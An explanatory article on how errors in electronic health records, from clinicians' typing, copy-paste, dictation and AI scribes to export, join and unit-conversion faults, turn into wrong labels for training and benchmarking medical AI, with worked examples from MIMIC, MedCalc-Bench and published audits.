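# Errors in clinical records and their effect on testing and training medical AI

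## How a patient's record becomes a label for medical AI

Developers train and test medical AI systems on patient records. Both tasks need cases with known answers, called labels, such as that a patient has had a stroke or that a patient's kidneys work at half the normal rate. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and testing counts how often its answers match them. Developers almost always take labels from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient, rather than going back to the patient. Several people and programs handle the information before it becomes a label, and any of them can introduce an error.

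MedCalc-Bench is a public test of whether models can work out medical scores from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found that at least 27% of its test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They also found that grading by the original labels made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

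### Coded fields, notes and the MIMIC dataset

An electronic health record holds coded fields and free-text notes. Coded fields take a number or an entry from a fixed list, such as a blood result with its unit, a date of birth, or a diagnosis code. Most diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in which I63 stands for cerebral infarction, a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel. Free-text notes hold whatever clinicians wrote or dictated, such as the history the patient gave and what the examination found. When the patient leaves, a doctor writes a discharge summary that gathers most of this into one document.

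Hospital archives are mostly closed to outside researchers, so much of the work on medical AI and on record errors relies on one exception, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produce together. Researchers can use it after completing a training course and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which covers 546,028 hospital stays and 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. About 141,000 of these patients were seen only in the emergency department. A companion set, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, adds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports.

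MIMIC's makers copy the data out of the hospital's systems, rearrange them into research tables and remove identifying information. They shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The time between a patient's blood tests stays accurate, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have been in the hospital years apart. In the notes, software replaces anything it takes for a name or another identifier with three underscores. The makers deliberately left the data uncleaned so that they would resemble real clinical records, and they warn users about implausible values. MIMIC is therefore useful for studying errors, but it is risky to take labels from it without checking them.

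Even a diagnosis code is somebody's interpretation. Trained coders assign MIMIC's codes for billing after reading the signed notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Facts that matter little to the bill often have no code. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) found allergy codes for only 2,211 admissions in MIMIC, whereas the discharge summaries named at least one allergen in 169,595. Dataset builders therefore partly decide the labels when they choose a source. *ICD codes are insufficient to create datasets for machine learning* compares two ways of finding heart attack patients in All of Us, a research database. Codes identified 14,875 people and laboratory results identified 23,598, but only 6,531 people were in both groups.

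### A creatinine result on its way to a score

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests poor kidney function. Suppose a laboratory measures 1.5 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) in a 60-year-old man. The result goes into a coded field in his record. The doctor also types it into the discharge summary, but may mistakenly type 15 or copy last week's 1.1 from an older note. Either mistake is an entry error, meaning that someone enters a false or outdated statement in the record or leaves out one that belongs there.

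The next step is the export, where retrieval errors can arise. These are faults introduced when people export, join, convert or de-identify data. In MIMIC, for example, each kind of laboratory test has an identifying number, which researchers' scripts use to find its results. Some of these numbers changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and Johnson and colleagues restored them in version 3.1, about three months later. In the meantime, a script with the old numbers could have missed a test's results or picked up another test's. The hospital's own record may be correct even when the exported data are wrong, so the clinicians who use it would have no reason to notice the error.

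When a research team works from the note instead of the laboratory table, a person or program has to read "Cr 1.5" and fill in a field for creatinine. GPT-4 did this for MedCalc-Bench. It was the leading large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, at the time. Any difference between the note and the field is an extraction error. Ye and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin, two different proteins in the blood, and so recorded a value that is impossible in a human.

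The field is still not the label. MedCalc-Bench asks for medical scores, so its makers wrote scripts that put the extracted values into formulas. A common formula for kidney function is the 2021 version of CKD-EPI. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL it is:

estimated filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^(age)

The formula gives the man in the example a result of 53 milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body size. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark's code, lists more than 20 mistakes, including a 0.7 in this formula where the value for men should be 0.9. With 0.7, his result is 39, which is about a quarter too low and puts him in a worse stage of kidney disease.

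In the last step, scoring, MedCalc-Bench counts a numerical answer as correct if it is within 5% of the label. When the script's mistake produces a label of 39 instead of 53, the benchmark fails a model that answers 53 and passes one that happens to make the same mistake.

### A history of stroke on the same route

A past stroke is recorded less reliably, because it enters the record as someone's account. A woman who had a stroke ten years ago in another city may mention it on admission, forget to, or have her daughter mention it for her. The doctor may write "h/o CVA" (history of cerebrovascular accident), or copy an old line about a possible stroke that a later scan ruled out. A coder reads the note and may or may not add a code. In MIMIC, the de-identification software can then damage the sentence. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that it also removed some clinical terms and parts of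 section headings that identified nobody.

A team can turn a sentence in a patient's chart into a data field by having trained people read the chart and fill in a form, a method called abstraction. *Can administrative data be used for a national register* (Corbin, Denison and colleagues, 2026) drew on a New Zealand study that used this method. Clinicians read the progress notes and discharge summaries of stroke patients from 28 hospitals and recorded risk factors such as diabetes or an earlier stroke, entering "unknown" when they found no clear yes or no in the notes.

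Abstraction is slow, which is the main reason to use LLMs for it. Schwethelm and colleagues list hand-annotated sets of discharge summaries that contain a few hundred notes each. Using LLMs, and simple rules for the easier sections, they processed 300,720 summaries for about €1,900. Their table of past medical history has separate columns for the condition, whether it is current or past, and whether it belongs to the patient or a relative. If a program reads "father: stroke" and fills in "patient", the table will wrongly show that the patient had a stroke. Their checks found a subtler error, in which a note listed "Stents x2" without a body part and the LLM recorded "Coronary Artery Stents". Three doctors looked for such errors by comparing the extracted fields with the note, but this method cannot detect errors in the note itself, such as a wrongly recorded stroke.

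A team can use fields like these to build a benchmark, a fixed set of cases and labels for scoring and comparing models. Schwethelm and colleagues built one with 10,000 admissions. A clinician chose 19 diseases, and the patients were then selected by filtering the tables. The model being tested has to request parts of the history, examinations and laboratory results until it can name the diagnosis. In this benchmark, a history of stroke is information the model can request and no longer the label, so an error in it has a different effect.

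### Label noise, input noise and systematic error

Label noise means errors in the labels. In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognize COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The label was the result of a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. The test's estimated sensitivity is 80% to 90%, so 10 to 20 of every 100 infected patients would have the label "negative", even if their blood results were accurate.

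Input noise means errors in the text or values that the model receives. Suppose a doctor types 15 instead of 1.5 in a note. If the model is given that note but the label comes from the laboratory table, the label is correct, but the model has to answer from a wrong number.

The label and the model's answer can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a note records a stroke that never happened, the label is taken from that note, and the model reads the note too. The model answers "prior stroke", which matches the label, so its score goes up. Comparing the answer with the label cannot reveal the error.

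A second distinction is between random and systematic errors. A random error, such as a typing slip, occurs regardless of the kind of case. Yang and colleagues simulated random errors by switching the labels of randomly chosen patients, between 10% and 40% of the positives and 0.5% of the negatives. A systematic error recurs for one kind of patient, unit or formula. The wrong constant for men in the kidney formula is an example, since it lowers every man's result and leaves women's results unchanged. Repeating the work will rarely reproduce a random slip, but the faulty script will give 39 every time it runs.

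Errors in real records often have a pattern. In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) checked the codes for acute coronary syndrome (the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks) in 619,599 emergency visits. In 80.3% of the 1,647 visits with a code but no such diagnosis in the chart, doctors had suspected the syndrome and then ruled it out. A model trained on these labels may learn to identify patients whose doctors suspected the syndrome as well as patients who had it.

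### Counting errors in a 2-by-2 table

Researchers measure the quality of a set of labels by comparing it with a reference standard, a source that they treat as correct and that people often call "ground truth". *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard more cautiously, as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. Only an error-free reference standard would be a "gold standard".

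Corbin and colleagues checked whether New Zealand's administrative data correctly showed an earlier stroke. They compared the data, which are based on hospital codes, prescriptions and laboratory tests, with clinicians' reading of the notes as the reference standard.

| | Earlier stroke according to clinicians | No earlier stroke according to clinicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke in administrative data | 249 (true positives) | 66 (false positives) | 315 |
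| No earlier stroke in administrative data | 99 (false negatives) | 1,455 (true negatives) | 1,554 |
| Total | 348 | 1,521 | 1,869 |

(Confidentiality rules required rounding to multiples of three, so the counts are very slightly off.)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the data identify (249 of 348, or 72%). Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the data correctly leave out (1,455 of 1,521, or 96%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients with a positive entry who really have the condition (249 of 315, or 79%). Overall agreement is 91%, but the data miss more than a quarter of the earlier strokes, and writing "no stroke" for every patient would have achieved 81% agreement.

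PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. Nearly one in five of these patients, all in the hospital with a stroke, had had an earlier one. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in a group of 10,000 people of whom 2% had had a stroke, the data would flag 143 people correctly and 425 wrongly, a PPV of 25%. The real figure would differ somewhat because, as Bossuyt and colleagues warn, sensitivity and specificity also vary between settings. For the coronary codes, Amponsah and colleagues report a specificity of 99.7% but a PPV of only 72.4%, because fewer than one visit in a hundred involved the syndrome. For stroke codes, the systematic review *Accuracy of Electronic Health Record Data for Identifying Stroke Cases* gives PPVs from 31% to 97% across studies, so a figure from one hospital or one set of codes is weak evidence about another.

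Errors in the reference standard also affect all these percentages. Corbin and colleagues ran a second comparison, on whether the administrative data correctly identified current strokes, and then audited the apparent false positives at two hospitals. Stroke experts reviewed the full records of 67 patients who had a stroke code but were missing from the clinicians' study, and confirmed the stroke in 43 of them. The study had missed these patients mostly because nobody had referred them to the stroke service, they had died soon after admission, or the specialist nurse was on leave. At the larger hospital, correcting the count raised the codes' PPV from 62% to 91%.

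## Errors made when clinicians write the record

If a clinician writes something false in the record, a label based on it will be wrong even when the data is exported correctly and a program reads the note correctly. These errors can rarely be detected from the record alone, so researchers have to compare it with another source, such as the patient's memory, a recording of what the doctor said, or the hospital's log of the drugs that nurses gave. Each source reveals some errors but not others, so published error rates often measure different things.

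### What patients find in their notes

Patients can check statements that nobody else can, for example whether they came in about pain in the hand. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US healthcare organizations, conducted between June and October 2017. One was Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC data, although the survey covered outpatient notes, not hospital stays. Of the 136,815 people invited, 29,656 replied, and 22,889 of these had read at least one of their notes in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. Of those 22,889, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling, and about four in ten of that group (2,043) called the worst one serious.

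Patients reported these mistakes, and nobody checked their reports against the records. A patient may dispute a correct diagnosis or misread an abbreviation. Patients also miss errors, since few would notice a wrong potassium value. The 21.1% is the share of patients who said they had ever found a mistake, not the share of notes that contained one. It was 27% among those who had read four or more notes and 10% among those who had read one. People with a master's or doctoral degree reported mistakes about twice as often as people who had not gone beyond high school. The more educated group's records are probably no worse, so the gap suggests that many mistakes go unnoticed.

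Two of the organizations asked patients to describe serious mistakes. Bell and colleagues assigned each of 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes to one or two categories.

| What the mistake concerned | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 98 (27.5%) | The note listed lung cancer, but the patient had only ever had a collapsed lung |
| Medical history | 85 (23.9%) | A pianist came about hand pain, and the note said there was none |
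| Medications or allergies | 50 (14.0%) | A life-threatening allergy was missing before an operation |
| Tests, procedures or results | 30 (8.4%) | A summary gave two cancerous lymph nodes, the full report three |
| Physical examination | 24 (6.7%) | The note described parts of an examination that never took place |
| Things said or done at the visit | 24 (6.7%) | The note mentioned counseling that the patient did not receive |
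| Wrong patient | 23 (6.5%) | The note was about somebody else |
| Wrong side of the body | 12 (3.4%) | Left instead of right |

### Slips, outdated lists and omissions

Typing errors do the most damage in numbers, where one character can change a value and still leave it plausible. One patient in the survey said that a doctor had advised her to end a pregnancy as nonviable because the pregnancy sac measured 25 millimeters. She then found that the ultrasound report gave the measurement as 2.5 millimeters. According to an analysis of malpractice cases cited in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), incorrect information such as faulty data entry contributed to 20% of the cases reviewed, more than any other problem linked to electronic records.

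A wrong choice from a menu is harder to spot than a misspelling, because the result is always a valid entry. In the ICD list, I62 (some kinds of bleeding inside the skull) comes directly before I63 (a stroke from a blocked vessel). If someone clicks one line too high, a blocked-vessel stroke is recorded as a bleed, and software that checks for misspelled or impossible values will not flag the error.

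When a clinician writes in the wrong patient's record, that record gains facts about someone else, and the right patient's record lacks them. The survey's 23 reports of this error amount to roughly one for every thousand people who had read their notes. This rate is low, but a single wrong-patient note can make many labels false.

Medication and allergy lists can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. A list may be correct when a doctor writes it but wrong a month later, because a specialist at another hospital has stopped one of the drugs and the two record systems do not exchange data. The next doctor may then import the list into a new note, which gives the old information a new date. A dataset builder who wants to know what a patient was taking on a given day therefore needs to know when someone last reviewed the list with the patient, which may be earlier than the date of the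 note.

Omissions cause a different problem because they are ambiguous. If a note about a broken wrist does not mention diabetes, the patient may not have it, nobody may have asked, or the doctor may have thought it irrelevant. Dataset builders who treat every omission as "no" can create false negatives in the last two cases. The New Zealand clinicians who read stroke patients' charts avoided this by entering "unknown", but many datasets have no such option.

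### How a copied error multiplies

Much of the text in hospital records is copied. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The study counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. It found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and that 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher, although some of the text shared between authors may come from common templates.

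Duplicated text can be correct. A record of a penicillin allergy, for example, usually stays accurate from one visit to the next. Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a reasonable response to software that requires a new document for every encounter. Finding out how often copied text is wrong involves checking it against other data.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied copied text in notes from the intensive care unit of a teaching hospital in Portland, Oregon. The share of copied text in notes written by residents (doctors in specialist training) grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 residents' notes from 2022 against orders, scan reports, laboratory results and the log of drugs given, covering the 24 hours before the author last revised each note. The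 reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one. Of the errors, 320 were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving, 143 contradicted what had happened, and 58 were statements that had once been true but were out of date. One note said "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

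The 86% comes from a single reviewer applying a strict standard, which counted a drug missing from the plan as an error. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 review, cites an audit that found errors in 58% of notes with copied text. Grattan and colleagues did not check the typed passages, so their study cannot show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. They found that notes with a larger share of copied text had more outdated statements, but not more errors of the other two kinds.

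The greater danger for labels is that copies look like confirmation. Suppose an emergency doctor writes "possible stroke", and a resident copies the line into the admission note without the word "possible". A scan rules out a stroke the next day, but the resident pastes the paragraph into five daily notes and repeats it in the discharge summary. A neurologist and a physiotherapist each copy the history into their own notes. Ten notes by four authors now mention a stroke, nine of them as a fact, but their only source is the emergency doctor's guess.

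A team building a dataset might try to guard against errors by accepting a stroke only if two authors recorded it. If each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly recording a stroke in a patient who never had one, two doctors who take the history independently will both be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of such patients, or 1 in 400. If the second doctor copies the first, both will be wrong in 5%, or 1 in 20, and the second note adds no information. The real rate often lies between the two, because a patient's mistaken memory can mislead both doctors even when they interview the patient separately.

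Copies also make an error hard to remove. Steinkamp and colleagues describe "viral copies of errata" that spread until nobody can correct them, partly because the software offers no way to mark a statement as false. If a doctor in the example corrects the newest note, "stroke" remains in the older ones, and a program that relies on the majority of notes will keep the error. The study's ten-word search could help because it lets a team count how many times somebody wrote a statement afresh, though it would miss reworded copies.

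### Dictation and word error rate

Many doctors dictate their notes to speech recognition software. Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes dictated at two US health systems in 2016. They made a careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the note at three stages. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. That fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist edited it and to 0.3 after the doctor reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with errors that could affect a patient's care fell from 64% to 15% and then to 8% over the same stages.

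The software changed a patient's age from 17 to 70, reduced a list of four allergies to one, and added a "no" to a sentence about a blocked bile duct. In one note it dropped the words "as needed" from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor noticed, so the signed note lists the drug as one to take every four hours, regardless of pain.

These low final rates depend on two rounds of human editing. When doctors dictate straight into the record, as is increasingly common, only they check the text. The study also counted only differences between the note and the recording, so it would have missed a wrong dose that a doctor dictated and the software transcribed accurately.

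The 7.4 errors per 100 words are a word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

Every word has the same weight in this formula. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and software that writes "there isn't". One of five words is wrong, a rate of 20%, and the meaning is the opposite. In the notes studied by Zhou and colleagues, "to find a homeopathic provider" became "defined homeopathic provider", which counts as three errors in five words, or 60%, but is unlikely to harm anyone. In a 500-word dictation, the bleeding error would add only 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

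Ellis and colleagues gave two clinicians 298 patient utterances in which transcription software had made mistakes, taken from calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations in general practice. The clinicians judged whether each mistake would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked these judgments poorly. Measures that compare the meaning of two texts did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the utterances before discussing the rest, so clinical harm is also hard to measure. Most of their disagreements were over whether a mistake had no effect or a minimal one.

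Word error rates are also higher in conversation than in dictation. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, gives a rate of about 25% for mental health settings. The higher rate matters for a newer kind of software that works from the conversation between doctor and patient.

### Software that listens to the visit and drafts the note

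An ambient AI scribe records and transcribes a visit, then uses an LLM to draft a note, which the clinician should correct and sign. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports that documentation time per visit fell by about 30% in an Amsterdam heart clinic, but the drafts contained mistakes that no human typist would make. The stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which is easy to catch. After a patient talked about an earlier cancer, a draft included the line "continue chemotherapy", which is more dangerous because it sounds like something a doctor would write. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, scribes may also attribute a statement to the wrong speaker or keep one that somebody later corrected.

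Word error rate is of little use for evaluating notes that an LLM drafts from a transcript. It measures errors in the transcript, and the LLM can leave out or invent a fact even when every word of the transcript is right. Researchers therefore have to evaluate the notes directly.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found an omission in 64 drafts (18%), invented content in 41 (11.5%), and misplaced or misattributed content from the visit in 33 (9.3%). One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another wrongly listed diabetes as one of the patient's conditions. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused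 serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers who rated drafts from their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, so they may well have missed some errors.

A stricter comparison needs the recording or transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, most of them acted or recorded for research, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. The same model and one from a different company then tried to refute each finding rated important enough to check. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, and two recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had taken it back. Doctors checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

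The 31.3% still depends heavily on the standard of review. Fox and colleagues had a model review a sample of possible errors, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were counted as containing an error. The published error rates of two products may therefore differ because their reviewers applied different standards.

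Notes written by humans also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a company that sells an AI scribe, in which raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote about the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) reports a small trial with 18 pairs of notes, in which the AI notes scored slightly lower than the human notes for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) and clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).

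Some omissions occur because nobody says the information aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while acting out interviews about a patient's medicines. The 100 test interviews contained 2,160 data points, such as the name or dose of a drug. An LLM recorded 98% of them correctly from video and sound, and 81% from sound alone. It omitted 10 data points with video and 358 without it. For the strength and form of a drug, which people tend to read off the box in silence, accuracy fell from 97% with video to 28% without it. The comparison somewhat favors video, because the researchers had tuned the LLM's instructions on video recordings and the boxes were always at hand.

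Errors also seem to cluster in certain kinds of visit. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) said they saw errors often or always, and 20 (14%) judged the errors they saw significant or worse. More than a third reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history, and 31% reported more when the patient's first language was not English. These impressions come from a small convenience sample, and nobody checked them against notes. If they are right, the errors are systematic, and labels from scribe notes will be least reliable for patients who are already harder to treat.

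These figures describe drafts, but datasets contain signed notes, and how many errors remain in those depends on how carefully clinicians read the drafts. In the Davis pilot, physicians signed 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unchanged. Many of these may have needed no changes, since the physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. Of the British users, 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Meijer and de Jong admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after only skimming them, and they found this habit unsafe with AI drafts because the mistakes are so unexpected.

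Ontario's auditor general examined 20 AI scribes tested on simulated conversations and found that 9 had invented information and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The software did not have to make users confirm that they had read the note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that it should. A confirmation box would record who claims to have checked a note, but a hurried doctor can tick it without reading the note.

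### How an uncorrected draft becomes source data

Once a clinician signs an AI scribe's draft, it has the same standing as any other note. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. Other doctors who receive such a letter may copy the claim into their own notes. A coder may then turn it into a diagnosis code, and a research team may use the code as a label. By then it may be impossible to check what the patient said, because the recording may be gone. The Amsterdam clinic deletes its recordings after a week.

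Scribe software can also repeat its own errors. Some scribes use the patient's existing record to fill in details not mentioned during the visit. This helps when the record is right, for instance by supplying the name and dose of a drug that the patient calls "the water pill". But if an earlier draft wrongly added "diabetes" to the record, the next draft may repeat it, probably in new words that a search for copied text will not find.

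In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how often LLMs repeat a possible diagnosis that appears in only one passage of a record. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC. One LLM rewrote a passage in each record to add a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, worded as an open possibility. A second LLM summarized the hospital stay from the altered record. It included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. For five other LLMs, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as possible, and the usual scores for summary quality did not change noticeably. A program that extracts diagnoses from these summaries and ignores the word "possible" would record a disease that no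 doctor suspected.

The experiment used artificial errors, some of which were poor imitations of real ones. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records, which made the second LLM's output slightly but consistently worse than copied human text of the same length did. Having the first LLM reword the copied text without changing its content had no such effect, so the harm came from what the AI summaries contained, not from their being written by an AI.

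Models trained on AI-written notes may be affected too. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained successive generations of models on AI-written radiology reports. The later models largely kept the most common diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and lost rarer ones. In a similar test with notes on glaucoma patients, the terms that distinguish types of the disease became 78.5% less frequent. Hospital records are a milder case because they still include human writing, and clinicians correct at least some of the AI drafts.

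## Errors made when data are retrieved from hospital systems

Hospitals choose record systems for treating and billing patients, but researchers need the data in a different form. The programs that export the data select patients, join tables, match results to hospital stays, convert units and dates, translate local codes, split notes into sections and remove names. A fault in any of these steps can turn a correct record into a wrong label. Most of these faults are systematic, so they affect many patients in the same way and leave a pattern that a program can often detect.

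### Selecting patients and joining tables

A hospital may have several lists of its inpatients that do not always match. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model at the University of Michigan that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of an intestinal infection. They selected past inpatients from a research database by a code for the type of visit. Live use required faster data, so they used the hospital's census, a running list of who is in the hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.778 on the past patients and 0.767 in live use. (AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the infection than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5.) The gap is small and the margins of error overlap, but the team traced most of it to the data source rather than to changes in patients or care. Dataset builders can check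 their selection of inpatients by comparing its monthly count for each ward with the census. If a ward's count suddenly drops to zero, the ward's code has probably changed.

Linking datasets also restricts which patients are included. Johnson and colleagues warn that MIMIC's chest X-rays cover only emergency patients from 2011 to 2016, so a dataset that requires an X-ray for each patient leaves out everyone else.

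A join matches the rows of two tables by a shared identifier, and it can lose rows or multiply them. MIMIC's change log lists several causes of lost rows. In an early version, diagnosis codes could end in invisible spaces, so a search for the exact code "850" could find nothing. Until version 2.2, 713,117 rows (about 2.5%) in the log of drugs given lacked a hospital stay number, so a join by that number would have dropped them without an error message. Rows multiply when the identifier is too broad. If a patient has had three hospital stays and a script joins blood results to stays by patient number alone, every result appears three times, once under each stay.

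To catch both faults, the script should report the number of rows before and after each join, list identifiers that have no match, and flag exact duplicates. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting the course of intensive care, reports checks of this kind. Its data conversion kept every patient and removed 0.79% of rows as duplicates, and 38 encounters had no complete intensive care stay.

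### Choosing the right hospital stay

Emergency departments often take blood before the official admission time, and in MIMIC the results may have no stay number. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, met this problem when they built MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. Because the early results were often highly relevant to the diagnosis, the team included those from up to a day before admission that belonged to no other stay, and kept only the first result of each test. A stricter rule would have withheld evidence that the doctors had, and a window of several months would have included results from earlier illnesses.

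The basic test checks whether each event falls within its stay, with a stated allowance before admission. The recorded times can also be wrong. Before version 2.0, a bug in MIMIC made emergency visits that did not lead to admission appear to last minutes or less, which a chart of visit lengths would have shown. An earlier bug counted some ordinary ward stays as intensive care. Those stays may have had plausible lengths, so a dataset builder would have had to check them against the ward names to find the error.

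### A unit error in numbers

British laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per liter (µmol/L) and American ones in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). One mg/dL of creatinine equals 88.4 µmol/L. The conversion factor differs from test to test because it depends on the weight of the molecule. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the factors for converting millimoles per liter to mg/dL as 11.312 for creatinine (equivalent to dividing µmol/L by 88.4) and 18 for glucose.

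A British laboratory would report the 60-year-old man's creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL as 132.6 µmol/L. Suppose a range check accepts values from 0.2 to 30 mg/dL. The table shows how four faults affect his result and the kidney function that the CKD-EPI formula calculates from it.

| Fault | Stored value (mg/dL) | Estimated filtration rate | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 53 | Passes |
| Script reads 132.6 µmol/L as mg/dL | 132.6 | 0.2 | Fails |
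| Script ignores the comma in "1,5", as many European countries write 1.5 | 15 | 3 | Passes |
| Script converts with the factor for glucose | 2.4 | 30 | Passes |
| Join picks up another patient's result | 1.1 | 77 | Passes |

The accepted range for creatinine has to be wide, because a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a result of 15 mg/dL. A range check therefore catches errors of the full factor of 88.4, in either direction, but misses subtler ones. Comparing the man's results with his earlier ones would catch a jump from 1.4 to 15 overnight. It would not catch the use of glucose's conversion factor, which makes all his results 59% too high, but comparing the hospital's median with other hospitals' would. Neither comparison is likely to catch another patient's result of 1.1 in his record.

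Breger, Selby and colleagues (2023), in *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability of the NCCID*, cleaned a British database of COVID-19 patients from 25 hospital groups. They treated creatinine values below 20 µmol/L as suspect. Values below 0.5 were probably in millimoles, so they converted them. Values from 0.5 to 20 might have been in mg/dL, but they did not fit the patients' other kidney data, so the team discarded them. The team could not tell which hospitals had used which unit for urea, another kidney test, whose normal range is 2–7 in one unit and 6–20 in the other. For D-dimer, a clotting test, they phoned the hospitals to ask which unit they had used.

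Some unit errors occur before anyone exports the data. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a laboratory machine whose alarm code entered the result field and disrupted the automatic unit conversion. The laboratory report gave the patient's protein loss as 547.87 grams a day. Her doctor saw that this did not fit her condition, but a researcher who receives the number years later can catch the error only with the range check.

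### Dates and local codes

In the COVID-19 database, three hospitals entered dates with the day first in month-first fields. A program that reads the month first interprets 12/04/2020, meaning April 12, as December 4. The original cleaning program detected the error only when the swap produced an impossible month, as in 25/04, and left 1,664 wrong dates uncorrected.

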